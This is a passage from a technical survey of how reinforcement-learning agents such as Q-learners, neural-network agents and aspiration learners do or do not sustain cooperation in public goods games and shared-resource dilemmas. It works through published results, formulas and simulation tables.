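The ten-agent data store shows why. Since contributing always costs 1 − R, an agent that knows R can calculate the payoff of the action it did not take, without seeing anyone else's contribution, and can update both estimates every round. The discounted term is the same for both actions and cancels out. The gap between the estimates of free-riding and contributing then follows

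new gap = (1 − α) × old gap + α × (1 − R)

so it approaches 1 − R whatever the other agents do. If contributing starts ahead by 1 and α = 0.05, free-riding overtakes it after 18 rounds at R = 0.3 and 47 rounds at R = 0.9, where an agent averaging its own payoffs would need about 2,900.

This agent is no longer completely uncoupled, because it uses the payoff formula. A developer who gives agents the value of R to help them learn could therefore end their cooperation within an hour of play. Telling one agent in a pair would be enough, because that agent would free-ride from then on and its partner would learn to do the same. Free-riding is the best reply to a partner that almost never contributes.

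An agent could equalize the rates without knowing R by taking proportionally larger steps when it updates an action it rarely chooses. This satisfies the theorem's condition in the averaged equations, but in practice the large steps would make the estimates for those actions noisy.

### Is this cooperation a learning error?

Each agent in a cycling pair misses a gain of 1 − R, and several economists regard such cooperation as a mistake. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call high prices "genuine" collusion only if rewards and punishments sustain them. They call other high prices "spurious" because the algorithms overlook a chance to earn more.

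Calvano and colleagues' main target was simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in which memoryless Q-learners set prices well above the competitive level. Those algorithms started with very high estimates of what each price would earn and switched prices when the earnings fell short, rather than experimenting at random. Calvano and colleagues ran a similar pricing game 1,000 times for each setting, with a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Prices again stayed high when the starting estimates were high, but they almost always fell to about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, when the estimates were neutral and random exploration began at 100% and gradually faded. Calvano and colleagues add that Banchio and Mantegazza's agents also learn to defect if they explore more or start with neutral estimates.

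This is good evidence that the training schedule matters, but it comes from a game in which defecting is very profitable. A seller who slightly undercuts a rival nearly doubles its profit. According to a comparison in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024), this corresponds to a free-rider game with g near 1, or R near 0.5, where Proposition 1 leaves almost no room for cooperation anyway. We can infer little from it about agents at R = 0.9, which gain much less by defecting.

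*Less than meets the eye* (Lambin, 2024) attributes cooperation between such agents to simultaneous experimentation. Agents form their estimates while their partners are also experimenting, and these estimates persist after everyone has stopped. In the linear game, for example, suppose two agents with γ = 0 act at random until they have learned the average payoffs. Each partner contributes half the time, so contributing pays 1.5R on average and free-riding pays 1 + 0.5R. When the agents stop experimenting, both free-ride, but this now pays only 1, so they lower their estimates of it. If R is above two thirds, 1.5R is more than 1, and contributing soon looks better. If both switch at the same time, they earn 2R each and never go back. With γ = 0.9, the same calculation leads to joint contribution at every R in the dilemma range for a pair.

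Lambin also reports that prices remain above the competitive level when the original simulations by Calvano and colleagues are repeated without memory. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that memoryless algorithms with random exploration price competitively, but they made that claim about a market with identical products, and the original simulations had differentiated ones. How fast exploration fades could also matter. If the exploration rate starts above the threshold in Proposition 1 and falls slowly, a pair first settles on joint free-riding, the only resting point at that stage. The pair can then stay there, because free-riding remains a resting point at every lower exploration rate. If exploration stops abruptly, the agents have no time to correct their estimates of the value of contributing.

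If the cooperation is an error, better algorithms should exploit it. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found in simulations that some more sophisticated algorithms do exploit those that appear to collude. They argue that progress in algorithms may therefore solve the problem of apparent collusion in some situations.

Banchio and Mantegazza accept that their agents misjudge the payoffs. They argue that coupling sustains these mistakes even as the agents gain experience, and that the agents' settings predict when this will happen. The agents also benefit from their mistakes. At R = 0.9, an agent that corrected its error would gain 0.1 per round while its partner kept contributing, but once its partner stopped too, it would earn 0.8 less per round than under joint contribution.

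Another reply is based on what the people who deploy the agents would choose. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) models two operators who each pick an exploration rate and then let their Q-learners play. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium of this larger game, both operators earn more than they would from joint free-riding. An agent that never explores eventually free-rides against a partner that does, and profits from the partner's accidental contributions. Two agents that never explore can end up contributing together. An operator who sets exploration to zero therefore never does worse than under joint free-riding.

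But the theorem guarantees very little cooperation. At R = 0.9, an agent that always free-rides against a partner exploring at 10% earns 1.045, which is more than 1. In Conjeaud's simulations, equilibrium play alternates between joint contribution and joint free-riding, with phases in between when one agent contributes more than the other. Operators choose more exploration than would be best for the pair, because an agent that explores more discovers the gain from free-riding sooner and exploits its slower partner. Competition between operators therefore reduces cooperation but doesn't eliminate it.

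*Learned Collusion* (2023) takes the same approach with a different setting: the agents' choice rule can include a fixed bias towards cooperating. Such biases can be stable even when each operator picks the one with the highest payoff, so this cooperation is no longer an accident of training, at least from the operator's point of view. But neither reply allows an operator to switch to an agent that calculates the payoff of the action it did not take, and by Theorem 3 such an agent would free-ride.

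Whether or not we call the cooperation an error, both sides largely agree that enough random exploration removes it, as does information about the payoffs of untried actions.

### What happens in the very long run

Computer scientists had found it difficult to get memoryless Q-learners to cooperate. Moriyama, Nakase and colleagues (2017) describe a condition on the payoffs and learning settings that helps these learners cooperate, but supposed that the cooperation was fragile because one unlucky defection could lead to more. More recent work tests whether it is fragile using stochastic stability. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time agents spend in it does not fall towards zero as the exploration rate does.

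Xu and Zhao applied this test to two-player games that include the Prisoner's Dilemma. Without exploration, a pair can keep contributing forever. With a small constant exploration rate, only joint free-riding is stochastically stable. A pair can leave joint contribution through a series of single experiments, however far apart, but can leave joint free-riding only if both agents experiment at nearly the same time. At ε = 0.00001, an agent experiments about once in 100,000 rounds, but both do so in the same round only about once in 10 billion.

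*Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) derives an exact relationship between the learning rate, the payoffs and whether the agents learn to cooperate. Only joint defection is stable with ε-greedy exploration, whereas cooperation can also be stable with logit (Boltzmann) exploration, for some payoffs and learning rates. Under the logit rule, the probability of trying an action falls exponentially as its estimated value drops further below that of the best action. Agents that contribute together and estimate a low value for free-riding therefore hardly ever try it. A developer's choice between these two exploration rules can decide whether cooperation lasts.

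These results seem to contradict Proposition 1, under which less exploration makes cooperation easier. Xu and Zhao reran Banchio and Mantegazza's game with other settings and found that the averaged equations often predict the wrong effect.

| Change in the agents' settings | Prediction of the averaged equations | Result in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration from 0.1 to 0.00001 | More cooperation, over a wider range of R | Less cooperation up to R = 0.8, and hardly any below that |
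| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01 | No change | Much less cooperation up to R = 0.8 |
| Learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005, at exploration 0.00001 | Simulations should match the equations better | Cooperation only from about R = 0.9 |

In the averaged equations, two agents that start out identical stay identical. In a simulation, each agent updates on what actually happened to it, so differences build up until the pair falls into joint free-riding, from which it rarely escapes. Xu and Zhao take the exploration rate to zero while keeping the learning rate fixed, whereas Banchio and Mantegazza do the reverse, so their results describe different agents and can both be correct.

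Xu and Zhao also call the coupling cycles "the appearance rather than the essence" of this kind of cooperation. In their view, the cooperation lasts because exploration keeps raising the estimates of bad actions. When an agent tries a low-rated action, its estimate for that action moves towards a value made up mostly of the discounted value of its best action. In a pair at R = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, when both agents free-ride, each has an estimate of 10 for free-riding. If one tries contributing, the update pulls its estimate for contributing towards 0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.9, even if it was much lower before. The two estimates end up almost equal, so small disturbances can reverse their order. The pair then moves towards joint free-riding in something close to a random walk, with frequent steps back.

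This explains why high returns and high discount factors delay the collapse. In the simulations, the time until joint free-riding rose steeply with R. At a learning rate of 0.005, pairs eventually reached it even at R = 0.935, where a free-rider gains only 0.065 per round. Faster learning always shortened the wait at R = 0.7, but at R = 0.8 a moderate increase in the learning rate could lengthen it. Updating both estimates every round removes the delay. Xu and Zhao proved that with such updates, joint free-riding is the only lasting outcome for a pair, even without exploration. Their proof supports Theorem 3 without relying on averaged equations.

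The long-run result doesn't help much in predicting what a deployed pair will do. At an exploration rate of 0.00001, one agent takes about a million rounds to make ten experiments, so a pair that starts out contributing may keep doing so for as long as anyone uses it. The theorem concerns exploration rates close to zero, so it does not apply directly at a constant 10%. In simulations at that rate, agents still cooperate after 100,000 rounds when returns are high, and neither theory proves that they would ever stop.

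## What changes with memory, larger groups and neural networks

A memoryless Q-learner stops contributing when its payoff drops, whatever caused the drop. An agent with memory can base its choice on what its partner did, because it keeps separate estimates for each situation it can recognise. If each agent in a pair remembers both players' last actions, it can recognise four situations and keeps eight estimates instead of two.

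Because this agent uses its partner's actions, it is uncoupled but not completely uncoupled. The distinction matters less in a pair, because an agent can work out what its partner did from its own payoff. At R = 0.9, the four possible outcomes pay it 1.8, 1.9, 0.9 and 1.0. An agent that remembered only its last payoff could therefore tell the same four outcomes apart and would still be completely uncoupled.

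### How win-stay, lose-shift answers free-riding

Agents with this memory can learn a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, in which they contribute if both players did the same thing last round and free-ride otherwise. Suppose two agents follow it at R = 0.9 and agent A tries free-riding once.

| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contributes | Contributes | 1.8 | 1.8 |
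| 2 | Free-rides | Contributes | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Free-rides | Free-rides | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Contributes | Contributes | 1.8 | 1.8 |

A gains 0.1 in round 2 and loses 0.8 in round 3. In general the gain is 1 − R and the loss, one round later, is 2R − 1. Free-riding therefore lowers A's total discounted payoff if the discount factor γ is above (1 − R)/(2R − 1), which is 0.125 at R = 0.9. If R is below two thirds, no discount factor is high enough. Unlike memoryless agents, these agents can have a reason to contribute if they are patient, because an agent's action determines the situation in which both players choose next.

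Two other strategies can be equilibria for such a pair: always free-riding, and grim trigger, which contributes only after a round in which both agents contributed. Under grim trigger, if one agent free-rides while exploring, both then free-ride until they happen to try contributing in the same round. Win-stay, lose-shift returns to joint contribution in two rounds. At an exploration rate of 0.1, a pair that always followed win-stay, lose-shift would both contribute in about 82% of rounds.

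### Predicting how much of the time a pair cooperates

Agents that never stop exploring don't settle permanently on one strategy. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) therefore measures cooperation by the share of time a pair of agents spends in cooperative strategies.

They reasoned that an agent abandons a strategy when random variation reverses the order of its two estimates in some situation, which is most likely where the estimates are closest. Without exploration, the smallest gap is 1 − R when both always free-ride, and γ(2R − 1) − (1 − R) under win-stay, lose-shift. Cooperation is therefore the more stable of the two if the delayed loss from free-riding is more than twice the immediate gain. For a pair in the public goods game, their full condition, including the exploration rate ε, simplifies to

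γ > 2(1 − R) / ((1 − ε)(2R − 1 − εR))

At R = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the critical discount factor is 0.2/(0.9 × 0.71), or about 0.31. At R = 0.8 it is just over 0.85, and below about R = 0.78 no discount factor is high enough.

Meylahn and Schäfer compared this boundary with simulations of 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, running each from ten starting points for 200 million rounds. The boundary's predictions scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a measure that gives 1 for perfect classification and at most 0.5 for always guessing the same outcome.

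The boundary predicts well whether free-riding dominates. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether a pair spent more than half its time in joint free-riding, but between 0.6 and 0.7 at predicting the same for joint contribution. Near the boundary and on its cooperative side, pairs also spend much of their time with one agent contributing and the other free-riding, and the two agents take each role about equally often.

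The result also applies only to agents that learn and explore quickly. With learning and exploration rates well below 0.1, runs that started from different estimates could still differ after 200 million rounds, so for many slow learners the starting estimates would matter throughout any real deployment. The boundary also does not include the learning rate. Zheng and colleagues' 2026 review describes simulations of a game equivalent to R = 0.86 in which pairs cooperated most when they learned slowly and gave weight to future payoffs. Slow learners that gave future payoffs little weight still cooperated moderately.

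### A proof for agents that share their estimates

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners with this memory can move from constant free-riding to win-stay, lose-shift. The agents must begin with suitably optimistic estimates of what contributing is worth. For a pair at R = 0.9 and γ = 0.6, joint free-riding forever is worth 2.5 and joint contribution forever is worth 4.5. Without exploration, the change has three stages:

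1. Both agents free-ride, and their estimate for doing so after joint free-riding falls towards 2.5. Once it is below their estimate for contributing in that situation, they both contribute.
2. They still free-ride after joint contribution, so they alternate between the two. Their estimate for free-riding after joint contribution falls towards 3.25, the value of this alternation.
3. Once that estimate is below the one for contributing after joint contribution, they stop alternating and contribute every round.

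The starting estimate for contributing must therefore be between 2.5 and 3.25 after joint free-riding, and between 3.25 and 4.5 after joint contribution. If exploration and the learning rate are low enough, the agents still have a high probability of reaching win-stay, lose-shift, or at least the alternating stage. In simulations with 2,000 rounds per run, no pair learned to cooperate when agents chose their lower-rated action 20% of the time (an exploration rate of 0.4).

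The proof assumes self-play, which here means that both players choose their actions using a single table of estimates, so their strategies always change in the same round. Two separately trained agents have different experiences, so one may start contributing while the other still free-rides. The proof therefore covers copies of an agent that share and update one set of estimates, but not copies that start out identical and then each learn from their own logs.

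Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis. They point to earlier simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners switched between strategies but mostly played win-stay, lose-shift, so the outcome doesn't seem to depend on shared estimates, even though the proof does. They also trained a small neural network, first against a random partner and then in self-play. It learned win-stay, lose-shift after roughly 6,000 training iterations, but this result has the same limitation.

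### Neighbours on a grid

Memory is harder to use in larger groups. A ten-agent version of win-stay, lose-shift would contribute whenever all ten had acted alike in the previous round. At an exploration rate of 0.1, each agent goes against its strategy in 5% of rounds, so all ten follow it in only 60% of rounds. The group would free-ride in about 40% of rounds in response to these exploratory moves, compared with about 10% for a pair. An agent that remembered exactly who contributed in the previous round would also have to learn what to do in each of 1,024 situations.

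*Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents a much simpler view. It placed 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each played a five-player public goods game with its four nearest neighbours. Each agent saw only whether the contributors among those neighbours had been more numerous than the free-riders, less numerous or equal in number. It learned from its payoff in the game centred on itself.

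| How players adjust | Contributions persist from a multiplier of | R in a group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating neighbours who earn more | 4.59 | 0.92 |
| Q-learning | 3.29 | 0.66 |
| Q-learning, with the option to stay out | 2.02 | 0.40 |

The Q-learners sustained contributions at lower returns than the imitators did. They also used less information, because imitators need to know their neighbours' payoffs. These thresholds are the lowest returns at which any contributions survive. Just above the imitation threshold, at a multiplier of 4.60, only about 13% of players contributed.

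The two rules also sustain contributions in different ways. Under imitation, contributors survive in clusters, where they mostly benefit one another. Just above the Q-learners' threshold, the share of agents contributing fell from about half and then levelled off, with contributors scattered across the grid in no visible clusters. Most of those contributions came from agents that had seen more free-riders than contributors around them. In that situation, an agent's estimates for contributing and free-riding stayed close together and repeatedly changed order, so it usually free-rode but sometimes contributed. This resembles spontaneous coupling, though the agents here also respond to what their neighbours do.

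Agents on the grid cooperated only with a low learning rate and a high discount factor. The result also depends on what agents observe and how groups overlap. In another model described in the 2026 review, where groups overlap differently, contributions jump twice as the return rises, first from none to a moderate level and then to a high one.

### Groups in which everyone plays with everyone

The agents in the data store all share one resource, so a grid of neighbours is a poor model of them. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, simulated five memoryless Q-learners in a single group. At R = 0.9, the agents contributed 85% of the time after 500 rounds if they had a high learning rate and a low discount factor. They contributed about as often at R = 1.1, where contributing is in each agent's own interest.

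Five hundred rounds are too few to tell whether this result shows strong cooperation. By the averaging estimate used earlier for the data store, an agent in a group of five at R = 0.9 would need about 1,300 rounds to detect that contributing lowers its payoff. Mintz and Fu note that agents may settle on an action too early when payoffs are large relative to the amount of exploration. The similar results at R = 0.9 and R = 1.1 suggest that the agents had not yet learned which action gave the higher payoff.

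The settings that helped here are the opposite of those that helped on the grid. One likely reason is that these agents have no memory, so patience gives them no reason to contribute.

Banchio and Mantegazza's condition for coupling offers another way to approach the question. If we repeat their calculation for n agents whose estimates are always identical, a cooperative resting point exists when

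ε < 1 − √((1 − R) / (R(n − 1)))

For two agents, this is the original condition. The fraction under the root is the agent's own effect on its payoff divided by the others' combined effect, the same two quantities that determine influence. For ten agents, the condition allows exploration rates up to 49% at R = 0.3 and 89% at R = 0.9, so larger groups should cooperate more easily. But the calculation assumes that all ten agents switch between contributing and free-riding at once, and agents that explore independently are less likely to switch together as the group grows.

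In simulations by Conjeaud, groups of memoryless Q-learners played a game in which each agent received the average of what it would have earned in a pair with each other agent. The return was equivalent to R = 0.9 for two players. The average payoff fell as the group grew when the exploration rate was fixed at about 0.08. It was lower still when each agent's owner chose the rate, because one owner's choice had less effect on the group's cooperation.

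In that game, each contribution is worth less to any one recipient in a larger group, so the others' combined effect on an agent's payoff stays constant. The formula above would then predict no change with group size, which suggests that the decline came from agents no longer acting in step. In the data store, R stays the same as agents join, so the others' combined effect grows. This might help the agents stay in step, or it might only delay their learning that contributing lowers their own payoffs.

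None of these results shows that the coupling between two memoryless Q-learners persists as n grows with R held fixed, so two-player results don't justify predicting that ten agents sharing a data store will keep contributing.

### Neural networks in simulated shared resources

Tables of estimates become impractical when agents move around a map and see thousands of different scenes. Neural networks can handle such settings. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced the term "sequential social dilemma" for games in which cooperating takes a whole course of behaviour instead of one choice. Early work found that independent learners failed to cooperate in several such games. Two of the games became standard tests:

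- In Commons Harvest, agents eat apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Cooperating means leaving some uneaten.
- In Clean Up, apples stop growing when waste fills a river. Cooperating means cleaning the river, which earns nothing directly and takes time away from eating.

Clean Up is the closer match to a public goods game. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes how Hughes and colleagues checked in 2018 that it is a social dilemma for learning agents. They trained defectors, which could not clean, and cooperators, which received a small reward for the group's success, then mixed the two types. Groups of cooperators did better than groups of defectors, but a defector among cooperators did better still.

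More recent learners still perform poorly when they learn only from their own reward. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained independent agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that makes an action more likely when its result is better than the agent's estimate. Each agent had its own network and could see the whole map, including the other agents. The table compares total apples per 1,000-step episode for agents trained only on their own reward and for agents whose reward also included the others' average outcome.

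| Agents in Clean Up | Own reward only | Others' outcomes included |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 | 1,010 |
| 5 | 248 | 1,530 |
| 7 | 313 | 2,609 |

The self-interested agents rarely cleaned. Their totals varied so much across eight runs (95% confidence intervals of about ±200) that we can't tell whether their performance changed with group size. The gap between the two kinds of agents clearly grew, from a factor of about 3 to about 8. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also found that selfish agents did worst of all the methods tested in a different version of the game.

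In Commons Harvest, seven self-interested agents ate 211 apples per episode, while the best learners that took account of others' rewards ate 744. The self-interested agents stripped most patches early, eating their apples at step 46 on average, compared with step 349 for the other learners. The result hardly varied between runs in this game.

In a third game, Escape Room, an agent loses 1 point by pulling a lever. If enough agents pull it together, every agent waiting at the door gains 10, but those at the lever gain nothing. Self-interested agents earned essentially nothing in groups of every size from two to twelve. The game resembles a public goods game in which R is zero for the contributor, so the loss from contributing is as easy as possible to detect.

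Low contributions in Clean Up are harder to interpret. The agents may have learned that cleaning doesn't increase their own reward, or they may never have discovered that it makes apples grow. The other agents' higher totals show that 5 million training steps are enough to learn to clean, but their rewards also made the benefit of cleaning easier to notice. A researcher could separate the two explanations by training one agent alone on the map, where it would receive the whole benefit of its cleaning.

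Mohamed and colleagues also tested a control in Commons Harvest that rescaled each agent's own reward without using information about the others. With this control, the group's total rose from 211 to 302 apples, and the poorest agent earned more than the poorest agent under any other method they tested. Some apparent restraint can therefore come from a technical change to the reward rather than from concern for others.

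Independent neural-network learners often fail to cooperate in these games. But the games don't have a single adjustable return like R, so the results don't show whether such learners would keep contributing in a game as favourable as the high-return data store.

### What learning does when contributions are fixed

A group can also do worse as its members learn, even if contributions never change. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, placed 448 permanent contributors and 192 permanent free-riders on a ring of 64 locations. Contributors produced a resource that spread slowly from their location to neighbouring ones. Each agent used its own table of Q-learning estimates to learn only whether to stay or move one step left or right. Each agent could see resource levels and crowding at its own location and the two next to it.

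Contributors learned to move towards locations with more of the resource, but each one that moved added to the crowding there, which lowered everyone's payoff. Total production didn't depend on where the contributors stood, so these moves increased crowding with almost no benefit to the group.

| Who learned | Learning rates (contributors, free-riders) | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random movement) | none | 2,199 |
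| Free-riders only | 0, 0.05 | 2,205 |
| Contributors only | 0.05, 0 | 1,759 |
| Both | 0.05, 0.05 | 1,977 |
| Both, contributors four times faster | 0.05, 0.0125 | 1,599 |

In every combination of learning rates that Zhang and Zhao tested where contributors learned, the average total was 3% to 64% lower than under random movement. The loss was largest when contributors learned quickly and free-riders slowly. In some of these cases, clusters of agents travelled around the ring together because nearly all of them had come to prefer the same direction, even though they had no way to agree on one and neither direction had an advantage on the ring.

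When both types learned at the same rate, more training reduced the total payoff, from 1,977 after 200 episodes to about 1,590 after 1,400 to 1,600 episodes. Penalizing each agent during training for the crowding it imposed on others raised the total payoff after 200 episodes to 2,203, about the same as when agents moved at random.

The same could happen in the data store if the agents also chose when to read from it. All ten could keep doing their share of the upkeep but still slow each other down by learning to read just after each update. A developer who tracked only contributions would miss this slowdown.

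## Choosing a learning rule that reaches full cooperation

None of the learning rules described so far reliably brings ten agents to full contribution and keeps them there. A developer who can choose the rule could use some other rules that do lead to joint contribution and use only an agent's own actions and payoffs. These rules are slow in large groups and sensitive to noise, and they don't stop an agent with a different rule from free-riding.

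### Why missing the Nash equilibrium doesn't help

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem that uncoupled rules cannot always find a Nash equilibrium does not show that learners will avoid the equilibrium of a public goods dilemma, in which nobody contributes. Their proof uses a different kind of game, in which players want to avoid matching each other and the only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that players choose at random with particular probabilities. Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, point out that the theorem covers rules with no internal state beyond the player's current strategy. With extra internal variables, such as a forecast of where payoffs are heading, uncoupled players can reach the mixed equilibrium in Hart and Mas-Colell's game. Toonsi and Shamma also prove that every rule of the type they study fails in some other game.

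Universal free-riding is much easier to reach. It is a strict equilibrium, because any agent that contributes alone loses 1 − R. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) explains that, under several standard kinds of learning, players approach an equilibrium and return to it after small disturbances exactly when it is strict.

The results for completely uncoupled rules are similar. Babichenko proved that no such rule makes play settle permanently on a pure equilibrium (one without randomising) in every game that has one. But some completely uncoupled rules always lead to correlated equilibria, a broader class in which players' random choices can be linked. Talebi describes one, modified regret matching, in which a player switches towards actions that it estimates would have paid more. Reaching a correlated equilibrium doesn't help cooperation either. Contributing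 always pays 1 − R less than free-riding, so universal free-riding is also the dilemma's only correlated equilibrium.

### Aspiration learning

An aspiration learner repeats an action if its payoff was at least the learner's aspiration level, and tends to switch if the payoff was lower. If two agents have fixed aspirations between 1 and 2R, both are satisfied only when both contribute, because each earns 1 if both free-ride and a lone contributor earns R. In 2002 Michael Macy and Andreas Flache showed how such a pair can wander between outcomes until a lucky run of joint contribution makes contributing a habit for both. They called this stochastic collusion.

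A developer who doesn't know the payoffs can't choose the right level in advance, so many models let aspirations adapt. Tanabe and Masuda (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, use the update

new aspiration = (1 − h) × old aspiration + h × payoff

where h is the speed of adjustment. Adapting creates a new problem, because two agents that start with low aspirations and free-ride will come to regard a payoff of 1 as satisfactory. An occasional mistake can free them. The table follows a pair at R = 0.9 and h = 0.1, assuming for simplicity that agents always switch when dissatisfied.

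| Round | A (aspiration) | B (aspiration) | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contributes by mistake (1.00) | Free-rides (1.00) | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Free-rides (0.99) | Free-rides (1.09) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Free-rides (0.99) | Contributes (1.08) | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Free-rides (1.08) | Free-rides (1.06) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | Contributes (1.07) | Contributes (1.06) | 1.8 | 1.8 |

A's mistake gives B a higher payoff, so B is no longer satisfied with 1.0. B then tries to do better, which raises A's aspiration. By round 4, both are dissatisfied with joint free-riding and switch.

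This works only if B's aspiration is still above 1 after it has contributed alone in round 3. Tanabe and Masuda derive the condition for any Prisoner's Dilemma, and for a pair in the public goods game it becomes

h < 1 − √((1 − R)/R)

The limit is 0.67 at R = 0.9 and 0.18 at R = 0.6. Banchio and Mantegazza's limit on exploration for Q-learners has the same form.

Ray, Mookherjee and colleagues (1996), in *Evolving aspirations and cooperation*, proved a general result for two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma who switch actions with a probability that depends on how far their payoffs fell short of their aspirations. If aspirations adjust slowly enough and random disturbances to them are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run.

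That theorem does not cover ten agents. Suppose all ten agents in the high-return data store free-ride, have aspirations of 1.0 and always switch when dissatisfied. One contributes by mistake, earns 0.9 and goes back to free-riding. The other nine earned 1.9 in that round, so they are dissatisfied when they next earn 1.0, and all nine start contributing. They now earn 8.1 each while the tenth agent earns 9.1, and everyone is satisfied. The same sequence occurs in the low-return store, with final payoffs of 2.7 and 3.7.

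The group has gone from no contributors to nine in three rounds, but it is unlikely to reach ten. Once the free-rider's aspiration has risen to 9.1, the 9.0 it would earn by contributing falls short. Real aspiration learners switch less predictably than this, but the example shows that a large group can be satisfied without full contribution.

### Win-continue, lose-reverse

In 2003, Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler proposed an even simpler rule for dilemma games. Each agent changes its contribution by one small step per round, moving in the same direction as before if its payoff rose and reversing if its payoff fell.

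Suppose that in a pair, A starts by raising its contribution and B lowers its own by the same amount. The total stays the same, so A loses the extra amount it put in and B gains the amount it kept. A reverses and B continues, so both are now lowering their contributions. This reduces both payoffs, so both reverse. Each step up they take together raises each agent's payoff by 2R − 1 times the step size, and they continue until they are close to full contribution.

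These agents all change their contributions in every round, while directional learners in the Nax and Perc model often keep theirs the same or change them at random. Changing every round makes it much easier for the agents to move in the same direction together.

A high return doesn't guarantee full cooperation. Suppose ten agents start at half contribution and choose their first direction at random, and an agent that reaches either limit stays there while its payoff is steady. If six move up and four move down in the high-return store, the net increase of two steps returns 1.8 steps' worth of payoff to everyone. The six gain 0.8 after paying for their own step, and the four gain 2.8. Nobody's payoff falls, so nobody reverses, and the group ends with six full contributors and four free-riders. In the low-return store, the same increase returns only 0.6. The six lose by moving up, so they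 reverse. All ten then move down, lose, and climb together.

Across all possible first moves, the group reaches full contribution 66% of the time at R = 0.3 but only 25% at R = 0.9. The average number of contributors falls from about 9.1 to 7.5. At the higher return, more agents keep free-riding because nothing makes them reverse.

### Content and discontent agents

Young's trial-and-error rule gives each agent a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and one of four moods. A content agent usually repeats its benchmark action but occasionally tries another, and keeps the new one if it gives a higher payoff. If its payoff drops when it hasn't changed its action, the agent becomes watchful. If the payoff is still low in the next round, it becomes discontent and tries actions at random. If a content agent's payoff rises when it hasn't changed its action, it becomes hopeful, and raises its benchmark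 payoff if the improvement lasts.

Young proved that if a game has a pure Nash equilibrium and is interdependent, agents with a small enough experimentation rate ε will play such an equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time. A game is interdependent if any group that leaves out at least one player can affect the payoff of someone outside the group. The data store meets this condition because every contribution reaches every agent, so Young's rule leads to universal free-riding in the data store.

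A small change to the rule reverses the result. Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, use two moods and scale each payoff u to lie between 0 and 1. The rule works as follows:

1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action, except that with probability ε^c it tries a different one. The constant c is larger than the number of agents, so experiments are very rare.
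2. If its action and payoff both match the benchmark, it stays content.
3. If either differs, the new action and payoff become its benchmark. It is then content with probability ε^(1 − u) and otherwise discontent.
4. A discontent agent chooses at random in every round, and becomes content with its latest action and payoff with probability ε^(1 − u).

The important change is in step 3, where an agent whose payoff has risen may still become discontent. An agent that gains from free-riding therefore doesn't automatically keep doing it.

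In the high-return data store, with all payoffs divided by 10 and ε = 0.01, all ten agents are contributing and content with a payoff of 0.90 when one tries free-riding. The free-rider gets 0.91 and stays content with probability 66%. The other nine get 0.81, and each stays content with probability 42%, so about five become discontent and start choosing at random. Contributions fall, which lowers the free-rider's payoff, and it is soon likely to become discontent too.

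When all ten are discontent, they search until they all become content in the same round. The chance of this is 1% in a round where all ten contribute and one in 10^18 in a round where none does. The group therefore settles much more easily on arrangements with a high total payoff.

Marden and colleagues proved that in any interdependent game with finitely many actions, the arrangements that still occur for a positive share of the time as ε goes to zero are exactly those with the highest total payoff. In these arrangements, every player is content and has a benchmark equal to their actual payoff. The arrangements don't have to be Nash equilibria. For the data store, full contribution gives the highest total payoff at both returns.

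The interdependence condition matters because a worse arrangement can remain stable without it. Marden and colleagues give a two-player example in which one player affects the other but not the reverse, so the affected player cannot disturb the other. The same could happen in a data store if one agent did some of the upkeep but never read from the store.

### How long the search takes

The theorem describes a limit, and even two agents need a very small ε to get close to it. In Marden and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma example, each player gets 1/2 from joint cooperation and 1/3 from joint defection. From their figures, a pair with ε = 0.01 would cooperate only about 60% of the time. Reaching 95% would require an ε of about 0.000005.

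Larger groups take far longer to reach full cooperation. Ten discontent agents all contribute in the same round about once in 1,000 rounds, and twenty do so about once in a million. They must also all become content, and the table gives the chance that both happen in a given round when everyone starts discontent and ε = 0.01.

| Agents | R | Payoffs divided by | Chance per round |
|---|---|---|---|
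| 10 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 20 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10 | 0.3 | 4 | 1 in 100 million |

Agents can also become content one at a time, which shortens the search, but the search is still close to trying every combination. Talebi criticizes learning rules of this kind in general for the same reason, since their worst-case times grow exponentially. The scaling of payoffs also matters. Dividing them by 10 in the low-return store would make the chance a billion times smaller, yet an agent that sees only its own payoffs cannot know the highest possible payoff in advance.

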